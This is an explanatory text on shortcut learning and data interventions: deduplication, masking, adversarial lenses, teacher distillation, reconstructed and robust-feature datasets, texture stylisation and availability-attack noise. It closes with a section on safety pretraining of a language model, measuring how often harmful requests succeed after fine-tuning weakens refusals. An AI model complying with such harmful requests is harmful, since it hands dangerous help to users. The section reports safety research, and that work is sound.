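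Deduplication doesn't remove memorisation completely. According to the survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), models trained on deduplicated data were still more likely to continue a passage word for word if the prompt came from text that had many duplicates in the original collection. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) suggests this is because a method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes will miss some copies, and because there are several reasonable definitions of a duplicate.

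The size of the effect also varies. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023), deduplication reduced memorisation only slightly in Pythia, a family of open language models. The paper gives a possible explanation, which is that the deduplicated models went through their data one and a half times, bringing back some repetition. This can't fully explain the difference, since the models of Lee and colleagues went through their data twice. The studies also measured different things. Lee and colleagues counted copied text in freely generated text, where much-repeated passages are probably the most likely to appear, while the Pythia study counted memorised sequences across the whole training set.

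Deduplication addresses memorisation but has little effect on shortcuts. A duplicate filter would not remove the 500 images of healthy knees with a hospital tag, because each shows a different knee.

### Covering part of an image

The simplest way to hide part of an image is background masking. In a photograph of a waterbird, a person or a segmentation model (a network that outlines objects) marks the bird's pixels, and a program paints the rest grey so that the network being trained can't rely on the water. The developer must also mask the images the network receives in use. Pasting each bird onto a random background avoids the need to mask images in use, because the network trains on many backgrounds and none of them predicts the label. Neither method helps with a shortcut on the object itself, such as a ring on the bird's leg.

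Editing mistakes can severely reduce accuracy. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) analysed edits of this kind in a simplified mathematical model. Suppose an automatic editor replaces the background of a waterbird photograph and accidentally turns the bird into a landbird, while the label remains "waterbird". If a watermark that nobody has removed agrees with the label in every training image, the network can match the faulty image to its label only by following the watermark. In a simulation with otherwise perfect data, a single faulty edit among 1,000 examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. Penalising large weights during training made the model tolerate some errors, as did adding a few genuine examples in which the watermark disagreed with the label.

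If nobody knows where the shortcut is, a program can cover random parts of each image, a technique called CutOut. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, tested it on chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions to which they had added a marker that perfectly predicted the label. They compared the share of diseased cases that a network detected when the marker agreed with the label and when it did not. A difference of 0 means that the marker had no influence, and 1 means that it alone determined whether the network detected the disease.

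With a small square in a fixed place, CutOut left the difference on chest X-rays at 1.00, the same as after ordinary training, but lowered it on skin lesions from 0.78 to 0.45. It worked better when the square's position varied, lowering the difference on skin lesions from 0.84 to 0.28. It did nothing about faint noise spread over the whole image, because the noise remains visible around the covered patch. Random covering is also risky in medicine because the signs of disease are often small and a patch may hide them. Cropping each scan to the relevant organ is more precise, but it requires someone who knows the anatomy and has some idea of where the shortcuts are. Boland and colleagues cite a study of pneumonia in which preprocessing that included such a crop reduced the influence of misleading cues.

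### Training a lens to find the giveaway

A developer can also train a second network to decide what to hide. Minderer, Bachem and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, place a small network, the lens, in front of the main one. The lens receives an image x and produces an altered image L(x), which the main network then has to classify. The main network trains to reduce its loss as usual, while the lens trains at the same time to minimise

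−(main network's loss) + λ · Σ ‖xᵢ − L(xᵢ)‖²

The first part rewards the lens for making the main network fail. The second part is a penalty equal to the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels, multiplied by λ. Without this penalty, the lens could blank out the image. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the lens changes each pixel it paints over by 0.5, painting over a 500-pixel logo adds a penalty of 125λ, while painting over a whole image of 50,000 pixels adds 12,500λ. The lens therefore does best by altering small features that the main network depends on heavily, and many shortcuts are features of this kind.

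Minderer and colleagues applied the lens to self-supervised learning, in which a network trains on a task whose labels a program can generate, such as working out which way up a photograph is. Developers hope the network will learn what objects look like, so that they can reuse it for other purposes, but the network can also solve the task by using the orientation of text in a watermark.

In a controlled test, the researchers added a small arrow to CIFAR-10 images that revealed their orientation. They then froze the trained network and fitted a simple classifier to its output to recognise the ten classes. Accuracy was 17.8% without the lens and 76.8% when the lens was used to remove the arrow, close to the 81.8% that the network reached on images with no arrow. The gains on ordinary ImageNet photographs were much smaller, between 1.8 and 3.7 percentage points across four training tasks. Those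 photographs had already gone through preprocessing that earlier researchers designed by hand to remove known shortcuts, so there was less left for the lens to remove.

Müller and colleagues adapted the lens to ordinary classification with human labels. Their lens has two parts. One produces a mask A, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and the other produces a replacement image R. The altered image is

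I′ = A·R + (1 − A)·I

so the original image I remains wherever A is 0. The lens pays nothing until the average of A exceeds a limit ρ, and a rising penalty after that. With ρ = 2.5%, it can replace about 26 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image for free.

During training, the two networks sometimes fell into a cycle. Once the lens had removed the shortcut, the classifier stopped using it, so the lens was no longer trained to remove it and the shortcut returned. Müller and colleagues reduced the problem by also giving the classifier an unaltered copy of each image.

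The first experiment used CIFAR-10 training images with a coloured dot that identified the class, and test images without dots. The lens raised accuracy from 28.5% to 70.5%, compared with 75.1% for a network that had never seen a dot. In a second experiment, the network had to tell geese from pelicans, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. The lens raised accuracy from 51.9% to 74.1% when the shortcut was a logo, but only from 52.4% to 61.0% when it was a watermark across the whole picture. The smaller gain would be expected, since removing a larger shortcut incurs a larger penalty. The results on clean images show that the classifier had also learned the real features. They don't show how it would classify an image with a dot of the wrong colour, and it had kept learning what the dots meant from the unaltered copies in its training data.

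The evidence from real medical images is weaker. In heat maps of a collection of chest X-rays, the areas that most influenced the classifier moved from text in the corners towards the lungs. Müller and colleagues had no version of these X-rays without shortcuts, so they could not measure whether the diagnoses improved.

A lens can also erase the feature that the network ought to use. When Müller and colleagues set ρ well above the size of the dot, the lens altered too much of each image and accuracy on the originals fell. In Minderer and colleagues' orientation task, the lens changed the eyes and noses of dogs first, then their legs when changes were penalised less. Eyes show which way up a dog is, but they also help a network recognise dogs. In the knee X-rays, a lens might likewise remove the signs of arthritis before it removes the hospital's tag.

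Minderer and colleagues run each image through the network twice, with and without the lens, and combine the results to avoid losing information. This suits a general-purpose network whose later uses are unknown. But if a hospital wanted to stop a network from using the hospital's tag, the run without the lens would make the tag available again.

### When removing one shortcut exposes another

Real datasets usually contain several shortcuts, and removing one can make a network do worse on images where another is misleading. Li and colleagues documented this in 2023 and named it after Whac-A-Mole, the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. In one of their datasets, which consists of car photographs, the two shortcuts are the background and an object that tends to appear with the car.

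Alavi explains how this can happen in the simplified model, where each cue votes for a label. If a cue is right with probability p in training, the strength of its vote is log(p / (1 − p)). Suppose the car itself indicates the right label 88% of the time, the background 82% and the object 93%, which gives their votes strengths of 2.0, 1.5 and 2.6. A positive total in the table means that the votes for the right label outweigh those against it, so the network is correct. The car itself indicates the right label in every row.

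| Misleading cues in the photograph | Nothing removed | Background removed | Object removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Background | 3.1 | 4.6 | 0.5 |
| Object | 0.9 | −0.6 | 3.5 |
| Both | −2.1 | −0.6 | 0.5 |

At first, the network correctly classifies photographs that contain a misleading object, because the background happens to support the right answer. After the developer removes the background cue, the object influences the output more than the car does, and the network gets these photographs wrong. The network relies on the object no more than before, but the background no longer offsets the object's influence.

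The worst total still improves, from −2.1 to −0.6. Alavi proved that in this model removing more shortcuts never lowers worst-group accuracy, although it can lower accuracy for some groups. The order also matters, because removing the object instead of the background makes all four groups correct even though one shortcut remains. A developer who can remove only some shortcuts should therefore start with the strongest.

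Simulations matched the theory in 99.4% of 19,200 cases, and deep networks showed the same general pattern. These predictions assume that the shortcut has been removed from every training image. When it was removed from only half of them, just 35% of the expected losses appeared. Real cues may also overlap in ways that a sum of votes leaves out. *MiMu* (2025), which proposes a method for handling several shortcuts at once, describes their effects on one another as unknown and notes that a single token may carry information about more than one shortcut.

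The same difficulty arises in training without labels. An article from MIT's computer science and AI laboratory describes work by Joshua Robinson and colleagues on contrastive learning, in which a network learns to distinguish pairs of similar images from pairs of dissimilar ones. The networks tended to rely on the simplest features that solved the task. When the researchers made the pairs harder to tell apart, the networks got better at using some features but worse at using others, and seemed almost to lose the simpler ones. To fix this, the researchers trained networks on two versions of the task at once, the original and one with the features already in use removed. On images of vehicles, this improved the use of colour, shape and texture together. Like the doubled input of Minderer and colleagues, this method produces a network that uses more kinds of evidence, but it doesn't stop the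 network from using any particular cue.

### Guidance from a small clean dataset

Boland and colleagues leave the shortcut in the large dataset and restrict the data of a second network instead. They choose a small set of images that is free of the shortcut and has equal numbers of healthy and diseased cases, and train a teacher network on it. The main network, the student, trains on all the remaining images, shortcut included, and its loss has two parts:

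classification loss + Σ KL(studentₖ ‖ teacherₖ)

The sum runs over several layers of the networks. At each layer, a small classifier called a probe predicts the diagnosis from what the network has computed so far. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the student's and teacher's predictions are identical and grows as they move further apart.

Comparing the networks layer by layer helps because shortcuts lead to confident predictions too early in a network. A student that has learned to use added noise predicts the diagnosis with near certainty in its first few layers. The teacher has to rely on signs of disease, and its predictions in those layers are still uncertain, so training penalizes the student's early confidence.

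The experiments on chest X-rays used about 2,900 training images, a fifth of them for the teacher. The student's images had a marker that perfectly predicted the diagnosis, so a reweighting method would have had no counterexamples to emphasise. When the marker was a fixed square, its influence fell from 1.00 after ordinary training to 0.08, compared with 0.02 for a network trained entirely on clean images. On X-rays from another institution, the AUC rose from 0.55 to 0.76, about the same as the clean-trained network's 0.74. The influence of a noise marker fell only to 0.38. When the student imitated only the teacher's final answers, the influence of the fixed square was still 0.66.

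The teacher also helped when the data contained two markers, one for each class. In most cases the student came close to a network trained on clean images. The developer doesn't have to remove the shortcuts one by one, which avoids the problem in Alavi's example, but does need images free of all of them. A teacher trained only on ordinary photographs from ImageNet worked less well, leaving the influence of the fixed square at 0.24. Even 56 clean images of skin lesions, 5% of the training data, were enough to reduce the bias substantially.

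The researchers could easily obtain a clean set in these experiments because they had added the markers themselves and could use the original images. A hospital would have to select its clean images by hand. In a further test on synthetic brain scans, the shortcut was a slight distortion in the shape of the brain. The teacher reduced the distortion's influence, but not to the level of a network trained on undistorted scans. Someone assembling a clean set could leave out scans with visible tags but might well miss a distortion like this one, which the teacher could then learn and pass on.

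## Training on reconstructed images

Reconstruction replaces the whole image, whereas cropping, masking and lenses leave most of it as the camera recorded it. Usually an encoder network compresses the image into a short list of numbers called a code, and a decoder network turns the code into a new image, which keeps the original label. The developer controls how much detail disappears by setting the length of the code or penalising complicated images.

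An autoencoder consists of an encoder and a decoder trained together to reproduce their input. Its loss is usually the squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels, so training needs no labels.

### Whether to rebuild the test images too

After training, the developer has to decide whether the ordinary images the classifier receives should also pass through the encoder and decoder. If they do, a hospital tag that the reconstruction erases will be missing from both training and test images, but every image will lose some detail in use. If they don't, the classifier will have trained on smooth images but will receive sharp ones, possibly with tags that were absent from its training images.

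Even a slight mismatch between the images a classifier was trained on and the images it is given can lower its accuracy. In *What do Deep Networks Like to See?*, Palacio, Folz and colleagues (2018) trained an autoencoder on about 92 million photographs from Flickr, then used it to reconstruct the inputs to five classifiers that had been trained on original ImageNet photographs. The reconstructed photographs differed little from the originals, but accuracy fell by 1.2 to 3.8 percentage points.

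In that experiment, the classifiers were trained on original images and tested on rebuilt ones. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) measured the opposite mismatch by training a classifier on CIFAR-10 images rebuilt with a method designed to resist adversaries. Its robust accuracy was 77.3% on the training images, 62.5% on new images rebuilt the same way and 48.3% on ordinary new images. The first drop is overfitting, and the second, of about 14 points, comes from testing on ordinary images instead of rebuilt ones.

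The 62.5% was measured on images altered after rebuilding, whereas a real adversary would alter the photograph beforehand, so it doesn't show how well a system would do if it rebuilt every image it received. *Revisiting Role of Autoencoders in Adversarial Settings* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2020) tested that situation with a plain autoencoder in front of a CIFAR-10 classifier. The autoencoder lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 89.7% to 88.3%. Against an adversary who knew both networks and could change each pixel value by 5/255 of the brightness range, it raised accuracy only from 2.6% to 5.1%. It helped more when the adversary had to prepare the attack on a substitute network, raising accuracy from 42.8% to 66.3%. On handwritten digits, it also helped considerably against the fully informed adversary, unless the permitted changes were large. For photographs, rebuilding the test images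 keeps them consistent with the training images but offers little protection against a well-informed attack.

### Why a plain autoencoder is a blunt tool

Suppose two numbers describe each photograph of an animal, the background colour b and the shape s. Both average zero. The variance of b is 9 and that of s is 1, and the two are unrelated in the general photographs used to train the autoencoder. The autoencoder is linear, and its code is a single number, a weighted sum of b and s. It multiplies the code by two further weights to rebuild the pair.

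Schneider and Vlachos (2022) explain in *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts* that the best such autoencoder keeps the direction in which the data vary most, called the first principal component. Here that is the background, so the rebuilt pair is (b, 0). The average squared error is 1 out of a total variance of 10, which means the autoencoder has kept 90% of the variance. Keeping the shape instead would have given an error of 9. If a developer rebuilds cow and sheep photographs this way, and the cows stand on grass, the classifier receives the whole background shortcut and no information about the animal, so it would have been better to train it on the original photographs.

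Training the autoencoder on the biased photographs themselves causes a different problem, because the autoencoder learns to infer an animal's shape largely from the background. If background (b) and shape (s) have a correlation of 0.8, with positive values of both typical of cows, the code becomes roughly 0.96b + 0.27s, and the decoder computes the rebuilt shape as 0.27 times the code. For an ordinary cow on grass, with b = 3 and s = 1, the rebuilt shape is 0.84, close to the truth. For a cow on an unusual background, with b = −3 and s = 1, it is −0.70, which is more like a sheep, while the label is still "cow". The reconstructions of these unusual photographs therefore no longer teach the classifier to ignore the background, as the originals could have.

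Suppose the images also contain a small watermark with variance 0.04, unrelated to the background and the shape, and the code has room for two numbers. The autoencoder keeps the background and the shape, which make up 99.6% of the variance, and drops the watermark. The developer wanted the watermark removed, but the autoencoder dropped it because it is small. An autoencoder trained on squared error would drop a hairline fracture for the same reason.

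Practical autoencoders are non-linear, and their limits are harder to predict. Schneider and Vlachos point out that a non-linear encoder could in theory store any amount of information in a single number, since a real number has unlimited digits. A short code therefore doesn't guarantee that any particular detail will disappear. In practice, though, autoencoders tend to produce blurry images.

Schneider and Vlachos also built a decoder that reconstructs images from the internal layers of a trained classifier, and compared it with a plain autoencoder of the same architecture. They then trained new classifiers on each set of reconstructed images. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the images reconstructed from the third-last layer of one network had a pixel error of 0.13, compared with 0.05 for the autoencoder's images. But new classifiers trained on the images from that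 layer reached 43% accuracy, compared with 37% for those trained on the autoencoder's images, because the layer had retained more of what the task required. Images reconstructed from the last layer, which holds only 100 numbers, gave 31% accuracy, below the autoencoder's 37%.

A rebuilt image's fidelity to the original is a poor guide to its value for training. But a classifier that relies on grass would keep the grass in its reconstructions, just as a good one keeps the animal. The images also drifted towards typical examples. In reconstructions from successive layers, a black girl in a photograph lost first her fluffy hair, then her skin colour, and ended up as a white woman. An oddly written 9 became a 7. These images would keep their original labels in a rebuilt training set, and Alavi's simulation showed how even one such mislabelled image can push a network towards whatever shortcut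 remains.

### What fitted autoencoders reveal about a classifier

To find out which information each classifier uses, Palacio and colleagues kept the classifier fixed and trained the decoder of their general autoencoder further with the classifier's error signal, so that it learned to preserve whatever helped that classifier. This recovered most or all of the lost accuracy, and four of the five classifiers were slightly more accurate on the reconstructions from their fitted decoders than on the original photographs. Accuracy also fell less with the fitted decoders when the researchers added random noise to the input.

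The images fitted to one classifier were then given to the others. VGG-16, Inception v3, ResNet-50 and AlexNet are well-known image classifiers, and AlexNet is the oldest of the four.

| Images (accuracy, %) | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 71.4 | 77.1 | 74.0 |
| Plain autoencoder | 67.6 | 74.4 | 71.2 |
| Fitted to VGG-16 | 71.6 | 74.0 | 73.0 |
| Fitted to Inception v3 | 45.6 | 76.7 | 45.4 |
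| Fitted to ResNet-50 | 7.1 | 72.5 | 74.9 |
| Fitted to AlexNet | 1.0 | 53.8 | 9.3 |

The images fitted to VGG-16 worked well for the other networks, while those fitted to ResNet-50 were almost useless to VGG-16. Palacio and colleagues conclude that networks differ in how much of an image they use, and that ResNet-50 may need 10% or less of the available signal. That figure comes from accuracy, which does not measure information directly. The fitting also left a checkerboard pattern across the images for AlexNet and ResNet-50, and a yellow-brown tint on those for Inception v3. VGG-16 had never trained on checkerboards, so it may have failed on ResNet-50's images because of the pattern rather than missing information.

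Whichever explanation is right, an image that keeps everything one network needs may be unusable for another. However, none of these classifiers was trained on the reconstructions, and a network that was might learn to ignore the checkerboard.

### SimpleBits: making each image simpler

A developer can penalise information directly instead of limiting the length of a code. *When Less Is More* (Schirrmeister, Hooker and colleagues, 2022) proposes SimpleBits, which measures the complexity of an image with a generative model, a network that assigns a probability to every possible image. The model was trained on a large collection of tiny photographs. More probable images need fewer bits to store, and in practice they are visually simpler. An entirely black image, for example, needs far fewer bits than a busy photograph.

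A second network, the simplifier, turns each image x into a simpler image x̃. Its loss is

λ · [−log p(x̃)] + ℓ(f′(x), y) + ℓ(f(x̃), y) + ℓ(f′(x̃), y)

Here p is the probability from the generative model, ℓ is the classification loss, y is the label, and f and f′ are the classifier before and after one step of training on the simplified images. A larger λ produces simpler images.

The term ℓ(f′(x), y) measures whether training on the simplified images helped the classifier with the originals. Without it, the simplifier could turn every photograph of a frog into the same green blob, which would be easy to classify but teach the classifier nothing. The term also reduces the mismatch between training and use, since the simplifier does well only if the classifier can handle ordinary images. The researchers gave this term ten times the weight of the other two classification losses and did not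 push the simplifier to simplify any image whose original the classifier still had trouble classifying.

They tested the method on four sets of images with distractors:

- A handwritten digit next to a picture of clothing, in random order, with the digit as the label. The simplifier removed the clothing.
- A digit covered with random noise. The noise disappeared.
- A digit blended with a photograph. Only slight traces of colour remained from the photograph.
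- A photograph with horizontal or vertical stripes, where the label was the direction of the stripes. The simplifier removed nearly everything except the tips of the vertical stripes.

The distractor did not predict the label in any of the four sets, so these sets do not test whether the simplifier removes shortcuts. The striped photographs suggest what would happen with a real shortcut. Suppose a developer wanted to classify the objects in the photographs, but every ship in the training data had vertical stripes and every plane had horizontal ones. The simplifier would receive the same reward for keeping the stripes and deleting the objects. The stripes take little information to store and predict the label perfectly, so the simplifier would probably keep them, as with the information bottleneck.

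Without added distractors, simplifying the images lowered accuracy, more so for CIFAR-10 than for simpler datasets such as handwritten digits. At a given number of bits, SimpleBits retained more accuracy than blurring, JPEG compression or a simplifier trained only to stay close to the original pixels. It therefore preserves more of the information useful for the original task than a plain reconstruction of the same size.

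Training on reconstructed images may be more useful for finding shortcuts than for removing them. The simplified CIFAR-10 images often showed little more than a red texture for cars, blue for planes, or a dark lower half and a bright upper half for ships. Some images of other objects with these features were misclassified as cars, planes or ships. Schirrmeister and colleagues treat these patterns as possible shortcuts to investigate, because a classifier trained in the ordinary way may not depend on them.

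SimpleBits can also be combined with dataset condensation, which replaces a training set with a few synthetic images per class. The condensed images could lose most of their remaining bits with little further loss of accuracy. For chest X-rays, the condensed images differed at the bottom of the lungs, where a white region indicates fluid, so the retained information matched what radiologists look for.

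Another compressor, a 2021 method by Dubois and others that Schirrmeister and colleagues cite, treats photographs with the same caption as versions of one another and stores only what they share. It reduced ImageNet photographs to as little as a thousandth of their size without lowering accuracy, but this result came from classifying the compressed codes directly, and the method did less well on reconstructed images. It would remove a grass background only if some photographs captioned "cow" had been taken away from grass.

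### Rebuilding images from robust features

Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt images to remove cues that an adversary can easily reverse, like the weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' model. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it still does so after the worst permitted change to the image. Useful features that are not robust are called non-robust. Nobody can list these features for photographs, so the researchers used an adversarially trained network to select which features to keep.

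Let g(x) be the numbers in the network's penultimate layer, the last one before it chooses a class. For each training image x with label y, the procedure is:

1. Pick another training image at random as a starting point, whatever its label.
2. Change its pixels in 1,000 small steps to reduce ‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖₂, the distance between the numbers for the new image x_r and those for x. Keep every pixel within the permitted brightness range.
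3. Add x_r to the new dataset with the label y.

Suppose x is a frog and the starting image is a truck. The procedure changes the truck image until the robust network's internal numbers match those for the frog. Fine patterns that the robust network doesn't use should remain as they were in the truck image. Because the starting images were chosen at random, these leftover patterns no longer predict the label, and learning them would not help a new network predict it.

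The researchers trained networks on CIFAR-10 in several ways and tested them on the ordinary test images. The size of an attack is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to an image's brightness values, which run from 0 to 1. An attack of size 0.5, spread evenly over the 3,072 values in an image, changes each by only about 2/255.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, size 0.25 (%) | Robust accuracy, size 0.5 (%) |
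|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.8 | 82.5 | 70.9 |
| Ordinary training, images rebuilt with a robust network | 85.4 | 48.2 | 21.9 |
| The same, with random noise as the starting point | 84.1 | 48.3 | 29.4 |
| Ordinary training, images rebuilt with an ordinary network | 87.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Changing only the data raised robust accuracy against the smaller attack from 4.5% to 48.2%. Rebuilding the images with an ordinary network produced almost no robustness (last row), so rebuilding alone doesn't explain the gain. The results also held when the new network had a different architecture from the one that rebuilt the images, so the images were not just a way of copying one network's parameters into another.

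As a practical method, training on reconstructed images is worse than adversarial training, which gave higher ordinary and robust accuracy. It also requires a developer to train a robust network first, and that network is already better than the one the reconstructed images will produce. The experiment is more valuable as evidence that part of a network's fragility comes from its training data.

### Stronger attacks and a re-test in 2026

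Ilyas and colleagues tested their own result with attacks of up to 2,500 steps, and robust accuracy against changes of size 0.25 fell by at most two points. When later researchers used different attacks and, in some cases, larger changes, the robustness largely disappeared.

Many of them used AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that needs no tuning for each network. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack and applied it to dozens of networks with published defences. In all but one case it found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and in 13 of 49 cases the difference was more than 10 percentage points. A weak attack can fail because it searches in the wrong direction, which makes a fragile network look safe.

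*Can we achieve robustness from data alone?* (Tsilivis, Su and Kempe, 2022) found this problem in its own method of producing robust training data, then tested the dataset of Ilyas and colleagues and concluded that it did not provide real robustness either. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that Tsilivis and colleagues trained without data augmentation, the usual practice of randomly shifting and flipping the training images. Its own tests nevertheless found only limited robustness under AutoAttack, well below that of the adversarially trained networks used to rebuild the images. Several kinds of self-supervised training on the rebuilt images also produced no appreciable robustness.

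*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, January 2026) reports the most recent evidence, from a repeat of the experiment. A network trained on the rebuilt images reached 84.5% ordinary accuracy, almost the same as in 2019. When the attack could change every pixel value by up to 3/255 of the brightness range, robust accuracy was 42.2%, compared with 3.7% after ordinary training. It dropped to 9.3% at 5/255 and to 2.0% at 8/255, where an adversarially trained network had 61.6%. By the measure Ilyas and colleagues used, a change of 8/255 in every value has a size of about 1.7, so much of the apparent conflict with the 2019 figures comes from the strength of the attack.

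Crawford and colleagues also investigated why the protection fails. An attack may alter a feature that really does predict the label, or it may exploit a quirk of one network. To distinguish the two, they trained four more networks in the same way from different random starting points. These should learn much the same features but have different quirks, so if an altered image also changes their output, the attack has probably altered a real feature of the data. At 8/255, only about a tenth of the successful attacks left the output of the other networks nearly unchanged.

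So the network trained on rebuilt images was using fragile features that the rebuilding should have removed. As a further check, the researchers used this network to rebuild the images again. The new images looked like their random starting points, as images rebuilt by an ordinary network do. The images rebuilt by the original robust network had resembled the intended objects.

Crawford and colleagues argue that a robust feature can consist of many fragile ones. On this view, an image that shows a robust "frog" pattern also contains the pattern's fragile parts, which ordinary training can use. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* concludes instead that robust features are insufficient by themselves. If Crawford and colleagues are right, nobody has yet tested a dataset that contains only robust features, because the reconstruction procedure doesn't produce one. On either account, a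 developer who needs robustness against more than very small changes still has to train the network adversarially.

### Replacing the texture

Stylized ImageNet targets texture, a cue that its designers could name in advance. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used a style-transfer network to repaint each ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. The objects keep their outlines, but their surfaces take on brushstrokes and colours unrelated to the label. One cat may have the texture of a seascape and another that of a portrait, so texture no longer helps to identify cats.

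"ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture" tested whether networks classify by shape or texture, using pictures in which the two disagree, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, an ordinary ResNet-50 chose the shape 22% of the time. After training on Stylized ImageNet, it chose the shape 81% of the time, compared with about 96% for people.

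Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.1% to 60.2%. Some of this loss comes from the mismatch between painted training images and photographic test images, and some from the removal of texture as a useful cue, since fur and feathers help identify an animal. Training on painted and photographic images together gave 74.6%, and a final period of training on ordinary photographs raised this to 76.7%, slightly above the original 76.1%. These mixtures make texture available again, much as the unaltered copies did in the work on lenses, so they suit a developer who wants the network to use shape as well as texture, but are less suitable for one who needs it to ignore texture completely.

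Repainting also changes only what the style-transfer network treats as style. The outline of a hospital tag or the horizon behind a cow may well remain visible. In medicine, the texture of tissue can be a sign of disease, so repainting may remove information the trained network needs.

### Inherited blind spots and new shortcuts

The main weakness of this approach is that every reconstruction depends on the model that performs it. The plain autoencoder in the variance example misses anything small. When Ilyas and colleagues used an ordinary network as a control, the network trained on its reconstructions was almost as fragile. A better rebuilding model helps. *Inducing Data Amplification Using Auxiliary Datasets in Adversarial Training* (2022) rebuilt images with a better robust network and obtained more accurate and more robust classifiers. But a developer who rebuilds data because of an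 unknown shortcut can't be sure that the rebuilding model doesn't use it too.

People can't tell what a network will learn from reconstructed images just by looking at them. In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues changed each CIFAR-10 image very slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labeled it with that class. The labels looked wrong to people. A new network trained on these images still classified 63.3% of the ordinary test images correctly, having learned entirely from patterns that people cannot see.

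Those patterns also occur in natural photographs, so they were useful on the test images. An altered image can also contain an invisible pattern that occurs nowhere else. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied methods that deliberately add such patterns, as faint noise, to people's photographs to stop companies from training on them without permission. Networks trained on the altered photographs do badly on clean images. Earlier researchers had designed the noise in several ways, some of which took dozens of hours of computation for ImageNet.

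Yu and colleagues found that all of these methods create a shortcut. They separated the noise from the photographs and trained a linear classifier to predict each photograph's label from the noise alone. The classifier fitted between 91.5% and 100% of the examples, compared with 49.9% when it was trained on the clean photographs. They then generated simple noise in a few seconds, with a different pattern for each class, and it worked as well as the elaborate versions. The networks learned the noise rather than the objects, even though it was too faint to see.

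A decoder can accidentally leave the same kind of patterns that a saboteur would add on purpose. The checkerboards and tints that Palacio and colleagues found would become a shortcut if, for example, a hospital reconstructed its healthy scans with one version of a decoder and its scans of sick patients with another. When a decoder is trained with a classifier's error signal, there is also a risk that it will learn to add a faint mark for each class, because this would make the images easier to classify. In SimpleBits, the loss on original images discourages such marks, since they don't help classify images that lack them.

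Schneider and Vlachos check for artefacts by rebuilding the same images with a plain autoencoder of identical design. A distortion that appears in both versions probably comes from the decoder, not the classifier under study. A developer could also adapt the test used by Yu and colleagues, by subtracting each original image from its rebuilt version and checking whether a linear classifier can predict the label from the difference. A high score could mean that rebuilding added a shortcut or that it removed one, since removing the grass from photographs of cows also leaves a difference that predicts "cow". To tell which had happened, the developer would still need test images in which the suspected cue and the label disagree.

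## Rewriting text and training on another model's output

Developers can rebuild text as well as images. One language model rewrites documents, or produces outputs for another to imitate, and the second model trains on the result. As with images, the outcome depends on what the first model keeps, drops and adds.

The usual reason to rewrite a document rather than delete it is to keep its harmless facts. A web page showing a souvenir postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota, is disturbing, but it also records what happened there. A model trained without such pages might know less history.

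### Rewriting harmful pages

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used rewriting as one of several changes to the training of a 1.7-billion-parameter language model. They scored educational web pages from 0 (harmless) to 5, using the higher of two classifiers' ratings so that fewer harmful pages would slip through. This also produces more false alarms. One language model they tried as a classifier gave a 4 to an article about a student's robotic sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation exposure. Rewriting a wrongly flagged page does less damage than deleting it.

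What happened next depended on the score:

- **Score 0:** The page stayed as it was.
- **Scores 1 to 3:** Llama-3.1-8B, a small open language model, rewrote the page in a format such as a podcast or a classroom lecture. It had to put sensitive ideas in context, explain why they were sensitive, and make each sentence harmless even when read alone.
- **Scores 4 and 5:** A language model turned the page into a dialogue in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other politely refuses and explains why. Another step turned these dialogues into articles about ethics, which the paper calls moral education.

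The rewritten pages totaled more than 100 billion tokens. The Duluth page became a conversation in which a child asks about the picture and a parent explains what lynchings were. The part of the conversation printed in the paper mentions neither Duluth nor 1920, so rewriting can lose facts too.

The last change was to insert a special token as a warning marker at random positions in unsafe passages, amounting to 5% of their length. When the trained model writes an answer, a search procedure compares several possible continuations and discards the half for which the marker is most likely to be the next token.

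### How much the rewriting contributed

Maini and colleagues trained each version of the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, after which every version refused almost all such requests. Even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, so the researchers then fine-tuned each version on school maths problems and measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model complied with.

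| Pretraining data | Attack success after maths fine-tuning (%) | Average on nine standard tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All pages, unchanged | 38.8 | 42.8 |
| Only pages with score 0 | 43.8 | 42.7 |
| Score 0 and rewritten pages | 33.6 | 43.5 |
| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1 | not reported |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0 | 42.9 |
| Full method, with warning markers | 8.3 | not reported |

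The full method lowered attack success by 30.5 percentage points compared with training on the unchanged pages. Rewriting lowered it by 5.2 points, refusal dialogues by a further 8.5, moral education by 5.1 and the markers by 11.7. Compared with deleting every page scoring above 0, rewriting lowered attack success by 10.2 points. The paper describes moral education as the largest gain among the changes to the data, but its figures show larger drops from rewriting and refusal dialogues. The researchers added the changes in only one order, and another order might divide the drop differently. The markers had to be present in pretraining, as attack success was about 30% when the researchers introduced them only during instruction training.

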